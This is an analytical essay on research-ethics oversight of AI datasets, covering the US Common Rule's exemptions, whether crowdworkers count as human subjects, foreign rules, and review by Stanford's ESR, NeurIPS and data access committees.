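Whether a project needs review can depend on its purpose, even when the data stay the same. Jo and Gebru suggested collecting oral histories from people who seldom write online. A historian who records a farmer's memories to write about that farmer is outside the rule. A curator who makes the same recording to test whether language models understand rural speakers is seeking general knowledge, so the exclusion for oral history probably doesn't apply.

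A rule that excludes the dead can also cover only part of a project. The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) describes a plan to predict faces from DNA. The researchers wanted to build their model from the bodies of 400 dead people and check it on living donors. Only the living donors would be human subjects under the American rule. The committee that considered the plan also asked whether there were legal or ethical barriers to using the dead people's faces and blood, and whether anyone planned to sell the technology.

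### Photographs scraped from the web

Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to scrape a million portraits from public websites and train a face detector. The rule applies to the team, the work is research, and most of the people are alive. But the researchers never communicate with them, and a publicly posted portrait is not private as the rule defines it. The people in the portraits are therefore not human subjects under the rule, and no committee has to review the dataset.

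However, some scraped pictures are private. The voyeuristic photographs that Prabhu and Birhane found in ImageNet show identifiable women who could reasonably expect that nobody was recording them, so the women seem to fit the definition of a human subject. A team curating such pictures could still avoid review, because the rule exempts secondary research (new research on existing material) that uses identifiable private information if the information is publicly available. The same exemption seems to cover the passports and résumés in CommonPool.

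The exemption depends on where the researcher found a picture, regardless of how it got there. The rule doesn't define "publicly available", so a committee could decide that a stolen or secretly taken photograph doesn't qualify, but only if someone brings it the question.

Analysis of a public photograph can bring it back under the rule. WHO cites research in which software inferred sexual orientation from photographs of faces more accurately than human judges did. If the researchers can readily tell who is in a photograph, such an inference generates identifiable private information. The inference was never public, so the exemption for public material arguably doesn't cover it. A team could therefore collect the photographs without review but need review for a later analysis.

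Federal agencies must consult experts on re-identification and reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, and they may change their interpretation through guidance. They could say that a recognisable face is always identifiable. That would help with hospital photographs that have had the names removed, but the exemption for public material would remain.

### Who decides that a study is exempt

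The question of exemption comes up more often with crowdworkers than with scraped photographs, because researchers deal with crowdworkers directly. The exemption most likely to fit is for "benign behavioral interventions". The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand, and the task must be brief, harmless, and unlikely to offend or embarrass them. The researchers must also meet a privacy condition, either by recording the answers without identifying anyone, collecting only answers that would do no damage if they leaked, or having a committee carry out a limited review of the safeguards.

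The federal rule requires a committee's involvement only for exemptions that depend on a limited review. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) overstate this requirement in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, where they write that only a committee can certify a study as exempt. According to HHS guidance, the regulations don't specify who decides whether a study is exempt, and don't require that person to be someone other than the investigator. The guidance cites section numbers from before the 2018 revision, but the current regulations don't name a decision-maker either.

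HHS recommends that investigators not decide alone whether their study is exempt from review, because they have a conflict of interest. A researcher who is eager to start is a poor judge of whether a task might embarrass someone. Universities can make this recommendation a requirement. At the University of Virginia, an experienced member of the committee's staff makes the decision. At Ohio State University, investigators typically wait about three weeks for an answer. A researcher at such a university who skips this step breaks its policy, even if the study would have qualified as exempt.

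HHS would also accept a quicker process in which an investigator completes a checklist of yes-or-no questions, files it with the university and starts work at once. This would suit many scraping projects, since a team can easily say whether it collected only public pages and whether it will contact anyone. The checklist would also give auditors a dated record. The process would work less well for crowdwork, because the central question has no easy yes-or-no answer.

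### Whether crowdworkers are human subjects

The question is whether the information describes the worker or was only provided by the worker. Information can be about a person even when the study as a whole is not. For example, a trial that measures patients' blood pressure aims to learn about a drug, but each reading is information about a patient.

Some crowdworkers are plainly human subjects. In a 2021 experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, one group of workers read a passage and wrote five questions about it, for 15 cents a question. Another group tried to write questions that a model would get wrong, and earned a further 15 cents for each success. The researchers were studying the workers, because they compared the two sets of questions to learn how the task affected what people wrote. A study like this could probably still qualify for an exemption.

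Labelling is much more common, and harder to classify. For example, workers might mark each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on, and researchers then train a model on the result. Kaushik and colleagues argue that these workers are assistants to the research team rather than human subjects, because their labels describe the text.

Kaushik and colleagues support this by arguing that the same task belongs in the same category whoever does it, so when researchers and crowdworkers do the same labelling, either both are human subjects or neither is. Researchers with small datasets often label the data themselves. For example, some teams have paid workers to highlight the passages that justify a label, while others have done the highlighting themselves. A linguist who labels sentences is not considered a human subject. If supplying any information that a study uses made someone a human subject,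 every research assistant would be one, which Kaushik and colleagues call absurd.

*Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) takes a broader view, which Kaushik and colleagues read as suggesting that all machine-learning crowdwork is research on human subjects. Shmueli and colleagues point out that workers fill so many roles, even within a single study, that it is hard to separate information about them from information that merely comes from them. Committees also disagree. Loyola University's policy covers any project that gathers data by interacting with people, even indirectly, and then publishes the data. Under Whittier College's policy, interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may fall outside the definition of human-subjects research.

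Kaushik and colleagues have the better reading of the regulation, because the words "about whom" apply to the whole definition. But the symmetry they draw between researchers and labellers is incomplete, since a researcher knows what the study is for and can stop labelling without losing the day's pay. They reply that such differences affect what a person is entitled to but don't change what kind of activity labelling is. They would protect labellers through employment law instead.

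That position is consistent, but it offers little to workers whom employment law doesn't cover. WHO, which adopts Kaushik and colleagues' categories, concedes that governments need to enforce labour laws better or revise them. London belonged to the expert group behind WHO's report, so this is not independent support. New Zealand's practice may be a better compromise. Ethics committees there may consider the safety of the research team, which could include crowdworkers' conditions, so a committee could protect labellers without classifying them as human subjects.

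#### Provoking a chatbot

The distinction between information "about" workers and information "from" them works worst for some of the most unpleasant tasks. In a 2020 study, Xu and colleagues hired crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and used the replies to train safer models. The information was about the chatbot, so the workers may not have been human subjects. But the team also sorted the workers' messages into types of offensive language, and suggested that later research might use these categories. Someone with the data could work out which workers were especially inclined to write a particular kind of abuse, or especially good at it.

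If the researchers had studied that, the workers would have been human subjects, and the study would have had trouble qualifying as benign, since researchers who ask people to write abuse have reason to expect that some will find it offensive. The project is therefore either outside the rule or likely to need more than an exemption, depending on the question the researchers use the data to answer, even though the workers spend the same hours writing the same insults. For tasks like this, a university would do well to require review whatever the federal definition says.

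#### How often researchers mention review

Researchers seldom report whether they sought ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues counted 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, and only 14 (2%) mentioned committee review or an exemption. The other 689 may still have followed the rules. Many may only have had workers label text, some authors may work where the Common Rule doesn't apply, and others may have obtained approval without saying so. But readers can't tell these cases apart. In the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction, researchers commonly seek review before collecting data from annotators.

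Two people checked 200 questions in Bayram's Turkish exam benchmark. They were unpaid volunteers, recruited through personal contacts, who agreed verbally to take part. Bayram is more open than most researchers, stating that the work never went to an ethics board and claiming no exemption. Kaushik and colleagues would probably not count them as human subjects, because the volunteers' judgements were about the questions. If every paper included a statement like Bayram's, readers could at least see how often researchers go ahead without asking an ethics board.

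### How splitting a project avoids review

A study can also avoid review when two teams split the work. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of three teams that paid crowdworkers to write material for datasets, one for judging whether one sentence follows from another and two for answering questions. Each team trained models on the material and published it with an anonymous number for each worker. These teams may not have needed review because they used information from the workers but not about them.

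In 2019 Geva and colleagues used published datasets to study the workers who had written the examples. They found that models trained on one group of workers' examples did not generalise well to examples by other workers. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. They had no contact with the workers and did not have their names, so they may not have needed review either. A single team that both collected the data and studied the workers would have needed it.

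The formula for a human subject shows why. The original teams obtained information about the workers through interaction but did not analyse it, so I was true and U was false. Geva and colleagues analysed information that they had not obtained through interaction, so I ∧ U was false again. If the worker numbers are anonymous, P is also false in both studies, and neither meets the definition, although the combined project would.

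Removing names protects workers from some misuse of the data, but it doesn't let anyone check how the researchers treated them. It also may not fully protect their privacy. A model that recognises a person's writing could perhaps link a worker's anonymous number in a harmless dataset to the same worker's number in a collection of insults.

The division can also be between a company and a university. WHO describes an experiment in which Facebook altered users' news feeds, for instance by showing fewer positive posts, to see whether people would express more sadness. Cornell University's committee did not review the study because the university's researcher worked only with data Facebook had already collected. Facebook said it had reviewed the experiment internally. These users were worse off than crowdworkers, who at least know they are doing a task for somebody.

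Kaushik and colleagues propose adding one word to the rule, so that it applies to anyone who "uses, studies, analyzes, or *releases*" information obtained through interaction. If R stands for release, the definition becomes

[I ∧ (U ∨ R)] ∨ P.

Under this proposal, a team would need approval before collecting a dataset that it planned to publish and that others could use to study the workers, even if the dataset left out their names. Later users would not need review as long as they did not try to identify anyone. Meta and Amazon, which runs a large crowdwork platform, helped fund the paper, but the proposal would increase oversight of crowdwork.

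The added burden would probably be modest, since many such projects would qualify for an exemption. A more serious problem is that dataset makers could avoid the new requirement by deleting the worker numbers. Other researchers need those numbers to discover that a model has learned the habits of a few prolific workers, as Geva and colleagues did. If approval is slow, the amendment could make datasets less informative without improving anyone's treatment. It also wouldn't cover the Facebook experiment, because the rule doesn't normally apply to a company's own research.

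One team can exploit the same gap without publishing anything, by submitting a first study that collects everything but analyses only the labels, and later a second that analyses the workers from the stored, anonymised records. To prevent this, Kaushik and colleagues want committees to consider related studies together. This is difficult in machine learning, where researchers often think of questions after they have the data. A committee could instead agree with the team in advance on what would require another review, such as any analysis that compares workers with one another.

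### Rules in other countries

Several other jurisdictions exempt data that are public or anonymous. According to WHO, UK projects don't need ethics approval if they use social media data, location data, or anonymised health records under an agreement. A university may still ask for review under its own policy. WHO reports that the European Union's research ethics legislation doesn't require committee review for anonymised data, or for reuse of data when people gave broad consent and a committee approved the original collection.

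European researchers must also consider data protection law. A team in France that scrapes identifiable faces may not need ethics review but still need a lawful ground for keeping the pictures. The GDPR also covers records whose names have been replaced with a code, if someone holding the key could restore the names. However, it relaxes some of its requirements for scientific research, and WHO notes that it doesn't distinguish between academic and commercial research.

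Canada's national policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, governs institutions that receive money from the three federal research agencies. Its exemption for material in the public domain is narrower than the American one, because it applies only if the people in the material have no reasonable expectation of privacy. A Canadian committee would therefore have good reason to review a dataset that contained voyeuristic photographs, even if anyone could download them. This seems a better test than the American one because it depends on the pictured person's expectation of privacy as well as on whether the picture is public, though it is harder to apply to a million pictures whose origins nobody has checked.

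India is stricter about health data. Its medical research council requires ethics review for the use of health-related datasets and for new uses of medical records. WHO points out that researchers can't fully de-identify voice samples or genomes, which is a good reason not to rely on anonymity alone.

### Planned changes to the American rule

The 2018 version is still the basis of the American system. In June 2026, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the online edition of the federal regulation, listed the same main sections. But HHS has put a rewrite of the rule on the government's regulatory agenda.

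Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, reports that HHS intends to change how it defines undue influence over vulnerable people, and that the administration considers the current framework outdated. In *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards*, butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026) say the plan would also create more exceptions to committee review. Both accounts come from opponents of the administration, and an entry on the agenda does not by itself change any rules.

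If HHS does widen the exemptions, fewer dataset projects will go to a committee, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' amendment would send more. Committee review is the main way the rule protects people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), so when a project avoids review, the people it studies lose most of the rule's protection.

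### Changes after approval

A dataset may not match what the committee approved. Duke University's committee had reviewed the project behind DukeMTMC, the campus video that its makers withdrew in 2019. According to the university, the researchers departed from the approved plan by filming outdoors instead of in a defined indoor space, and by letting anyone download the footage without safeguards. As a result, passers-by had less chance to avoid the cameras, and strangers could use the footage for any purpose.

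The Common Rule requires committees to have procedures to ensure that researchers report proposed changes to a project and wait for approval before making them, except to remove an immediate danger. But this relies on researchers to report the changes. The rule also requires further review at least once a year for projects that go before the full committee, but this requirement normally ends once only data analysis remains. A team often publishes its dataset at about that stage, so the release may get no new review unless the researchers ask for one.

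WHO finds that committees examine AI research too early, before many of the risks have appeared, and often neglect later reviews for lack of resources. In one of its examples, a researcher in New Zealand obtained chest X-rays for a project that a university committee had approved. The researcher removed the patients' identities and shared a dataset with researchers around the world. Later work showed that software could match different X-rays of the same person, so anyone with a named X-ray of a patient might be able to find that patient in the dataset. The platforms that hosted the dataset received a request to take it down.

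A committee could have caught DukeMTMC's departures from its approved plan by comparing the finished dataset with that plan before release. The rule already allows a committee to observe the research or send someone else to do so, and checking where a team filmed and who can download the footage might take an afternoon. This comparison would not have caught the X-ray problem, because the danger came from a technique that researchers demonstrated later. To address that problem, the dataset's makers need a way to contact everyone who has a copy.

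WHO is right that one early review isn't enough, but moving the review later would be a mistake, because a committee can insist on informed consent only before data collection starts. Adding a short second check before release would be more useful, especially because nobody can reliably withdraw a dataset once people have copied it.

### Coordination, expertise and authority

WHO's report is about health research, but most of its other criticisms apply equally to datasets of faces or conversations. One is that committees work separately, so a project that gathers data from several countries may receive conflicting instructions. A study run through social media may have no local institution whose committee could review it.

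The difficulty grows quickly with the number of countries. FHIBE has photographs of people from 81 countries and areas. If each had its own committee, with an independent 95% chance of approving the plan without changes, the chance that all 81 would do so is 0.95⁸¹, or about 1.6%. Real committees don't decide independently, but a team that needed all their approvals would almost certainly have to revise its plan, perhaps in incompatible ways. Joint review would avoid this. WHO notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on relying on a central committee for clinical research at several sites, though countries would have to bring their standards closer together before they could share a committee.

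Committees also lack expertise in AI, and WHO finds that their members get too little training to make up for it. The Common Rule requires at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone from outside the institution. A committee may invite specialists to advise it, though they can't vote. WHO says committees often have no money for outside experts and many members are volunteers with too little time, so reviews can turn into box-ticking.

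A committee can ask for evidence that a face detector works without understanding how it works. It could have asked CommonPool's makers for the simple check that Hong and colleagues later ran on the face blurring. Requests like this leave the technical work to the researchers, who have the skills, and give lay members a number to ask about.

An American committee is limited in what it may consider, however expert its members are. Under the rule, it should weigh the risks to the research subjects, but not the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy. In reviewing a project like the model that distinguishes Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces, a committee can examine the participants' consent and privacy, but it should not reject the project because a government might use the model against other Uyghurs.

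Without this limit, a committee could block research because its members disliked the political implications. WHO also thinks that policymakers are better placed than review bodies to deal with effects on society as a whole. But because of the limit, a committee's approval is no evidence that a dataset is harmless to people who are not in the dataset, and dataset makers should not present approval as such evidence.

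### Companies that don't submit their research

Many of the largest datasets come from companies, and WHO finds that companies may not submit their research for ethics review. Some aren't used to doing so, some fear disclosing intellectual property, and some do work that doesn't legally count as research on people, such as analysing scraped data. According to WHO, nearly every large technology company has its own ethics committee, and others pay outside committees, some of which are for-profit. WHO considers corporate committees a potentially poor substitute. It adds that many large technology companies have disbanded their AI ethics teams or given them lower priority in recent years.

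Working with a public body doesn't necessarily bring a company under ethics review. Britain's National Health Service gave DeepMind, an AI company, identifiable patient records without the patients' explicit consent, and no research ethics committee approved the project. The two organisations argued that the patients had implicitly consented. It is hard to find out how often serious projects go ahead without review, because companies don't have to publish their internal decisions.

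Sending every company's datasets to the existing committees would overwhelm them. WHO suggests sorting projects by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, so that committees could concentrate on the most dangerous projects and review the others faster. It doesn't define the risk levels. WHO also suggests that committees ask researchers for an independently produced risk assessment. This is probably the more important suggestion, because a team that graded its own project would have a reason to call it low-risk. For a large face dataset, the assessor could start by checking whether strangers can identify the people in it and whether anyone asked for their consent.

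## Reviewing datasets that ethics committees do not cover

The makers of a dataset may have no legal duty to consult an ethics committee, but they usually want funding, publication or access to existing data, which others control. Stanford University ties a review to research grants, and the NeurIPS conference ties one to publication. Data access committees decide who may use existing data.

### Stanford's review of grant proposals

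Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without review by the university's ethics committee, because it studies software and not people. In 2020 a group of scholars there created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which applicants must complete before a partner programme releases their grant. The first partner was Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the review they designed works:

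1. Applicants attach a statement of about a page to their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then state principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and say how their own design applies them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and forwards those it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants see only the comments.
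4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must respond.
5. Those applicants reply by email or in a meeting, for as many rounds as it takes.
6. The panel makes a recommendation, and HAI decides whether to release the money.

The Stanford Ethics and Society Review's form for applicants, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, includes an example about sensing software that employers or authoritarian governments might use for surveillance. In the example, the applicants adopt the principle that the people being sensed should have control, and commit to running the software on the user's own device so that the data never leave it.

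In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals. It asked the teams behind all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones to respond, and eventually supported all 41. One large project was to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether software designed to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to work with experts in educational equity, test the tutors on diverse groups, and design them for classrooms with a teacher present.

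For 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised risks that the applicants hadn't mentioned. Researchers from 23 of those projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those the panel hadn't asked to respond would do so only if required.

The 58% figure probably overstates the review's effect. If the review influenced nobody in the 12 projects that didn't answer, the figure falls to about 38%. Some researchers had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, and the survey had no comparison group. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change to their project, though that is a respectable result for a one-page statement. Six more expected the review to affect their work later.

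Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in grants, by November 2024. Early applicants had complained that the instructions were vague, so staff added a list of common risks to the form, along with questions such as whose interests the project leaves out. Panellists advise applicants on whether their safeguards are adequate. If no feasible safeguard is enough, the ESR tells the funder that the benefits don't justify the risks.

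One team planned software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised from the new form's examples that somebody could use the software to find poisons. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and decided that existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the ESR, which began to develop guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The ESR has paid less attention to the people in datasets. In the first year, no small-grant applicant mentioned the problem of using public data without people's knowledge, and panellists raised it for only two of the 35 proposals.

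### Ethics review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS introduced ethics review in 2020. *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) reports that from 2021 the conference could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. It has rarely done so. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers that year, and the organisers assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected one because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

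The organisers initially left the separate track for datasets and benchmarks out of ethics review, which was odd because that track has proportionally more ethical problems than the main one. They added it after reviewing had begun, and then rejected one of its 10 flagged papers partly for ethical reasons. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 81 dataset papers in 2022 and that 31 had a confirmed problem. The problem was serious in 25 of these, and in another four it was so severe that the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance.

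NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 107 of 976 dataset papers that year, or 11%, compared with 3% in the main track. By the organisers' count, the rate for dataset papers had been 25% the year before, and they concluded that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Reviewers may instead have raised fewer false alarms, since 50 of the 81 flagged papers in the 2022 report had no apparent ethical problem.

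For 2026 the track is called Evaluations and Datasets, and its rules demand more information from authors:

1. Authors submit their dataset with a Croissant file, a machine-readable description that includes the dataset's limitations, known biases, sensitive information and intended uses. The organisers may reject a paper without review if the file is missing or contains only placeholder text.
2. Software checks that the links work and the required fields are present. Reviewers then judge whether the answers are adequate, and whether the authors explain what claims the dataset can support.
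3. A reviewer flags the paper if it seems to raise an issue under the conference's code of ethics and the reviewer can't confidently judge how serious the issue is or suggest a remedy. NeurIPS gives the example of a child-safety dataset that seems to need restricted access. Reviewers deal with clearer problems themselves.
4. Ethics reviewers, who volunteer for up to five papers each, comment on the risks and recommend changes. The authors and the other reviewers can see the comments but not who wrote them.
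5. The programme committee decides. NeurIPS (2026), in its call for ethics reviewers, describes the process as non-punitive and reserves rejection for gross violations. In past cases the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to resubmit.

The conference does not require authors to consult an ethics committee. The chairs explained in 2022 that access to such committees varies too much between countries.

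### Data access committees

A data access committee decides who may use a restricted dataset and on what terms. WHO notes that hospitals, universities and research consortia have set up many such committees, but that they have no widely accepted framework. Unlike ethics committees, they are supposed to promote data sharing as well as limit its risks.

A researcher who wants the data submits a request to the access committee, explaining what they will use it for. If an ethics committee has already reviewed the project, the access committee can check that the request follows its advice. If the project was exempt from ethics review, the access committee may be the only body that examines it, and can refuse the request or grant access with conditions. WHO warns that access committees may overlook harm to groups. For example, a study of a large health dataset could stigmatise an ethnic minority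 without identifying any individual. WHO suggests that access committees consult outside experts.

Health New Zealand, the national service formed by merging 20 district health boards, has a governance group that reviews requests to use health data for AI. The service set up the group because the country had no specific law on AI at the time of the merger. If a doctor wants to use patients' X-rays to develop software that detects pneumonia, staff in the service's AI laboratory help the doctor fill in a questionnaire. The group then reviews the request from eight perspectives: technical, data, legal, ethical, equity, Māori, consumer and clinician. It also reviews proposals to use AI tools in the health system, so the doctor would have to return before hospitals could adopt the software. If the doctor wanted to use an existing product instead, the laboratory could test its accuracy and bias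 on New Zealand data.

The second review is an advantage because the group can compare the finished tool with what the doctor proposed. It is possible because one organisation controls both the records and the hospitals, whereas a university that shares photographs with strangers cannot control what they build.

### How the bodies compare

In the table, the example for archivists is the Archives and Records Association's complaints panel, and the ethics committee is one that works under the US Common Rule.

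| | Ethics committee | Stanford's ESR | NeurIPS ethics review | Data access committee | Archivists' panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Research on human subjects | Application to a partner grant programme | Mainly a reviewer's flag | Request for data | Complaint about a member |
| Timing | Before research starts | Before the grant is paid | After the paper is written | Before each user gets the data | After an alleged breach |
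| Members | At least five, including a non-scientist and an outsider | Professors from many departments | Volunteers from many fields | Varies; eight perspectives in New Zealand | Three members of the board |
| Harms considered | Harm to research subjects | Harm to society once the research is in use | Anything in the conference's code of ethics | Misuse of the data | Breaches of the association's code |
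| Powers | Can forbid or halt the research | Can advise the funder not to pay | Can advise the conference to reject the paper | Can refuse or limit access | Can expel the member |
| Independence | Usually part of the researchers' institution | Colleagues of the applicants; the funder has the last word | Reviewers and authors don't know each other's names | Some are independent; others belong to the data's owner | Run by the member's own association |
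| Follow-up | Yearly for riskier projects, until only analysis remains | Yearly, with the grant report | None after the decision | When somebody makes a new request | Appeal to the full board |

Only the ethics committee and the ESR normally act before a team collects its data. The ethics committee can forbid the research, while applicants whom the ESR opposes can still seek funding elsewhere.

### One face dataset before all five bodies

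Suppose a university team gathers 50,000 photographs of faces that photographers have posted online under open licences. It pays 200 crowdworkers to label each face as happy, sad, angry and so on, with five workers per picture. Each worker labels 1,250 pictures, which takes about three and a half hours at ten seconds a label. The team plans to let anyone download the result.

The ethics committee would read a short description of the project and probably decide that it doesn't need review, because the photographs are public and the workers are providing information about the faces, not themselves. If the team also wanted to study whether male and female workers label anger differently, the workers would become human subjects. The committee could then ask what the workers had agreed to and stop that part of the study, but it would have no more authority over the photographs than before.

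The ESR would see the project only if the team applied for a grant from a partner programme. Panellists would read the proposal and the statement, and would probably ask whether employers could use the data to build software that monitors their staff's moods. They might also ask whether the software would misread people from cultures missing from the photographs. They could recommend that the funder withhold the money.

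However, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) tells applicants not to discuss participants' privacy or pay in the statement, because the ethics committee will deal with those. This sensibly avoids duplication when the committee reviews the project. The committee would not review this project, so both bodies may fail to ask whether the people in the pictures had consented or what the workers earned. The ESR could close most of this gap by telling applicants to cover both subjects whenever the ethics committee has declined to review a project.

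At NeurIPS, the reviewers would have the paper, the Croissant file and the photographs. A conscientious reviewer would notice that an open licence is not consent and flag the paper. The ethics reviewers could ask how much the workers earned, whether any of the faces belonged to children, and whether the team could restrict access. They might also ask the team to state that the labels record what strangers thought a face expressed, which may differ from what the person felt. The conference could refuse to publish the paper, but the team could still put the dataset online or submit the paper elsewhere.

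A data access committee would be involved only if the team gave up its plan for open downloads. The committee would then see who wanted the data and why, so it could approve a psychologist's request to study how people read faces and refuse a company that sells software for monitoring call-centre staff. The company could still collect the openly licensed photographs itself, but it would have to pay for its own labels. The committee could not improve the pay of the workers, who would already have finished.

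Finally, the archivists' panel could act only if somebody complained and the team's curator belonged to the association. The panel would probably dismiss a complaint about consent, since the association's code exempts information that is already public. A complaint that the curator kept no record of why the team chose these photographs would be more likely to succeed. The panel could expel the curator, but the dataset would stay online.

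In this example, only the conference is likely to ask both whether the people pictured consented and how much the workers were paid, and only after the work is done. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, point out that different harms need different remedies. They associate research subjects with ethics committees, and data workers with labour law, unions and funders' standards. A funder could address the workers' pay here without a panel by making a minimum hourly rate a condition of the grant.

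### Whether review at publication comes too late

By the time a dataset reaches a conference, its makers may have no practical way to ask anyone for consent. One researcher interviewed about Stanford's review had the same problem even at the grant stage, because the panel raised concerns about data the team had already collected.

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) measured how much authors change their papers after an ethics flag. They studied ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, because it publishes rejected papers and their reviews. They compared the ICLR and later versions of 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and then appeared elsewhere. In 217 cases the authors had done nothing visible about the concern, and in another 153 they had mostly changed the wording. Only 76 (17%) had changed their methods or procedures.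 In the review histories of 25 papers, Nishi and colleagues also found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

Ethics review is probably more effective than the 17% suggests, because some flags are mistaken. Of the 2021 NeurIPS papers that two ethics reviewers examined, about 35% had no ethical issue according to both. If the same share of the ICLR flags were unfounded, about 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem. The 76 changes would then be 26% of those, so most authors with a real problem would still have left it in place. The study also leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, but some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

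Late review can still influence how a dataset is released. Of the 76 teams, 71 changed their procedures, a category that includes consent, access and oversight, and some removed identifying details. Expecting a review can also change what people do beforehand. One engineer at Stanford said the team decided to spend two hours thinking up harmful uses of its own technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel.

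Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require an ethics submission before the full paper. Requiring this for every paper would be a heavy burden at a conference with more than 13,000 submissions, but it might be feasible for new datasets of people, which usually take months to plan. Nishi and colleagues also want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether they addressed the concern. This would take little effort and make it harder to escape a justified objection by submitting to another conference.

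The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) recommends that ethics committees review high-risk AI projects when researchers collect the data and again when they publish. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues for reviewing research afterwards as well as beforehand. For the face dataset, the early review could deal with consent and pay, and the later one with access.

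### Whether reviewers share a standard

Reviewers often disagree about which papers need ethics review. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (23 × 22/882), so they were responding to something in the papers. But whether a paper went to ethics review still depended largely on who read it.

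Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often. When two of them reviewed the same paper, both said it had no ethical issue in 35% of cases, neither said so in 39%, and they split in the remaining 26%. They therefore agreed about 74% of the time. Two people guessing at the same overall rates would agree 50% of the time, so the agreement corrected for chance is

(0.744 − 0.501)/(1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.49.

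That is close to the 0.52 that experts reached when classifying benchmark papers for Bean and colleagues. It is good enough for advice but a poor basis for rejecting a paper when only one reviewer objects.

Reviewers disagree on some basic questions. In 2022, NeurIPS reviewers debated whether it was acceptable to download data from public repositories to train models. Members of Stanford's panel differed over how aggressively to point out problems and when to recommend rejection.

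Many checks don't depend on anyone's ethical theory. In 2021, for example, the NeurIPS organisers searched for the names of withdrawn datasets and found papers using them that reviewers had missed. The conference has since published a list of withdrawn datasets and a code of ethics, and the 2026 guidelines give examples of what to flag. Repeating the experiment with two committees would be an easy way to see whether these measures have helped.

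Reviewers need precedents for harder questions. Under the 2026 rules, ethics reviews of accepted papers are made public only if the authors choose. NeurIPS could instead publish short anonymous summaries of its decisions, which would let a reviewer of the face dataset see how the conference had treated earlier datasets.

### Whether self-written statements become routine

Grant applicants have an incentive to describe their projects as safe, and many of the ESR's first applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The form now requires a principle and a specific commitment for this reason, but a research team can keep such a commitment without reducing the risk much. For example, researchers working on a sensor that detects stress at work first said only that they would take users' privacy seriously. After a meeting and a further exchange, they promised to explain the importance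 of their privacy features in every paper about the project. The panel accepted this, although an employer who wanted to spy on staff could ignore those explanations.

The more detailed form has a similar weakness: its examples help beginners think of risks, but they also give applicants sentences to copy. One of the social scientists interviewed in the first year worried that statements would become "template-y".

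Independent readers are the main protection against this. The ESR's panellists found risks that the applicants had not identified in about three quarters of the small proposals. The European Union used a similar system in Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants completed an ethics checklist about their own project. Two or more outside experts then screened the proposals that needed a full check, and serious cases went on to a deeper assessment.

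Outside readers can judge whether a promise is sensible, but someone also has to check whether researchers keep it. Bernstein and colleagues planned to check each project annually as part of its grant report. Stanford HAI gives figures for proposals, money and types of risk, but not for how many promises were kept. A funder could list each promise with a deadline and withhold the last 10% of the grant until the team shows that it has kept them all.

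### How much influence these bodies have over companies

Reviewers who work through grants and conferences have little influence over a company that funds its own research and doesn't need to publish it. The Ada Lovelace Institute finds that many companies' internal ethics committees keep their procedures and decisions secret and make outside experts sign strict non-disclosure agreements.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a review before giving researchers something they need, such as permission to hire staff or interns. They cite a Microsoft Research programme that has considered the effects of research on communities and society, as well as on individuals, since 2013. Such reviews can improve research at a company that wants them, but the company can also abolish them.

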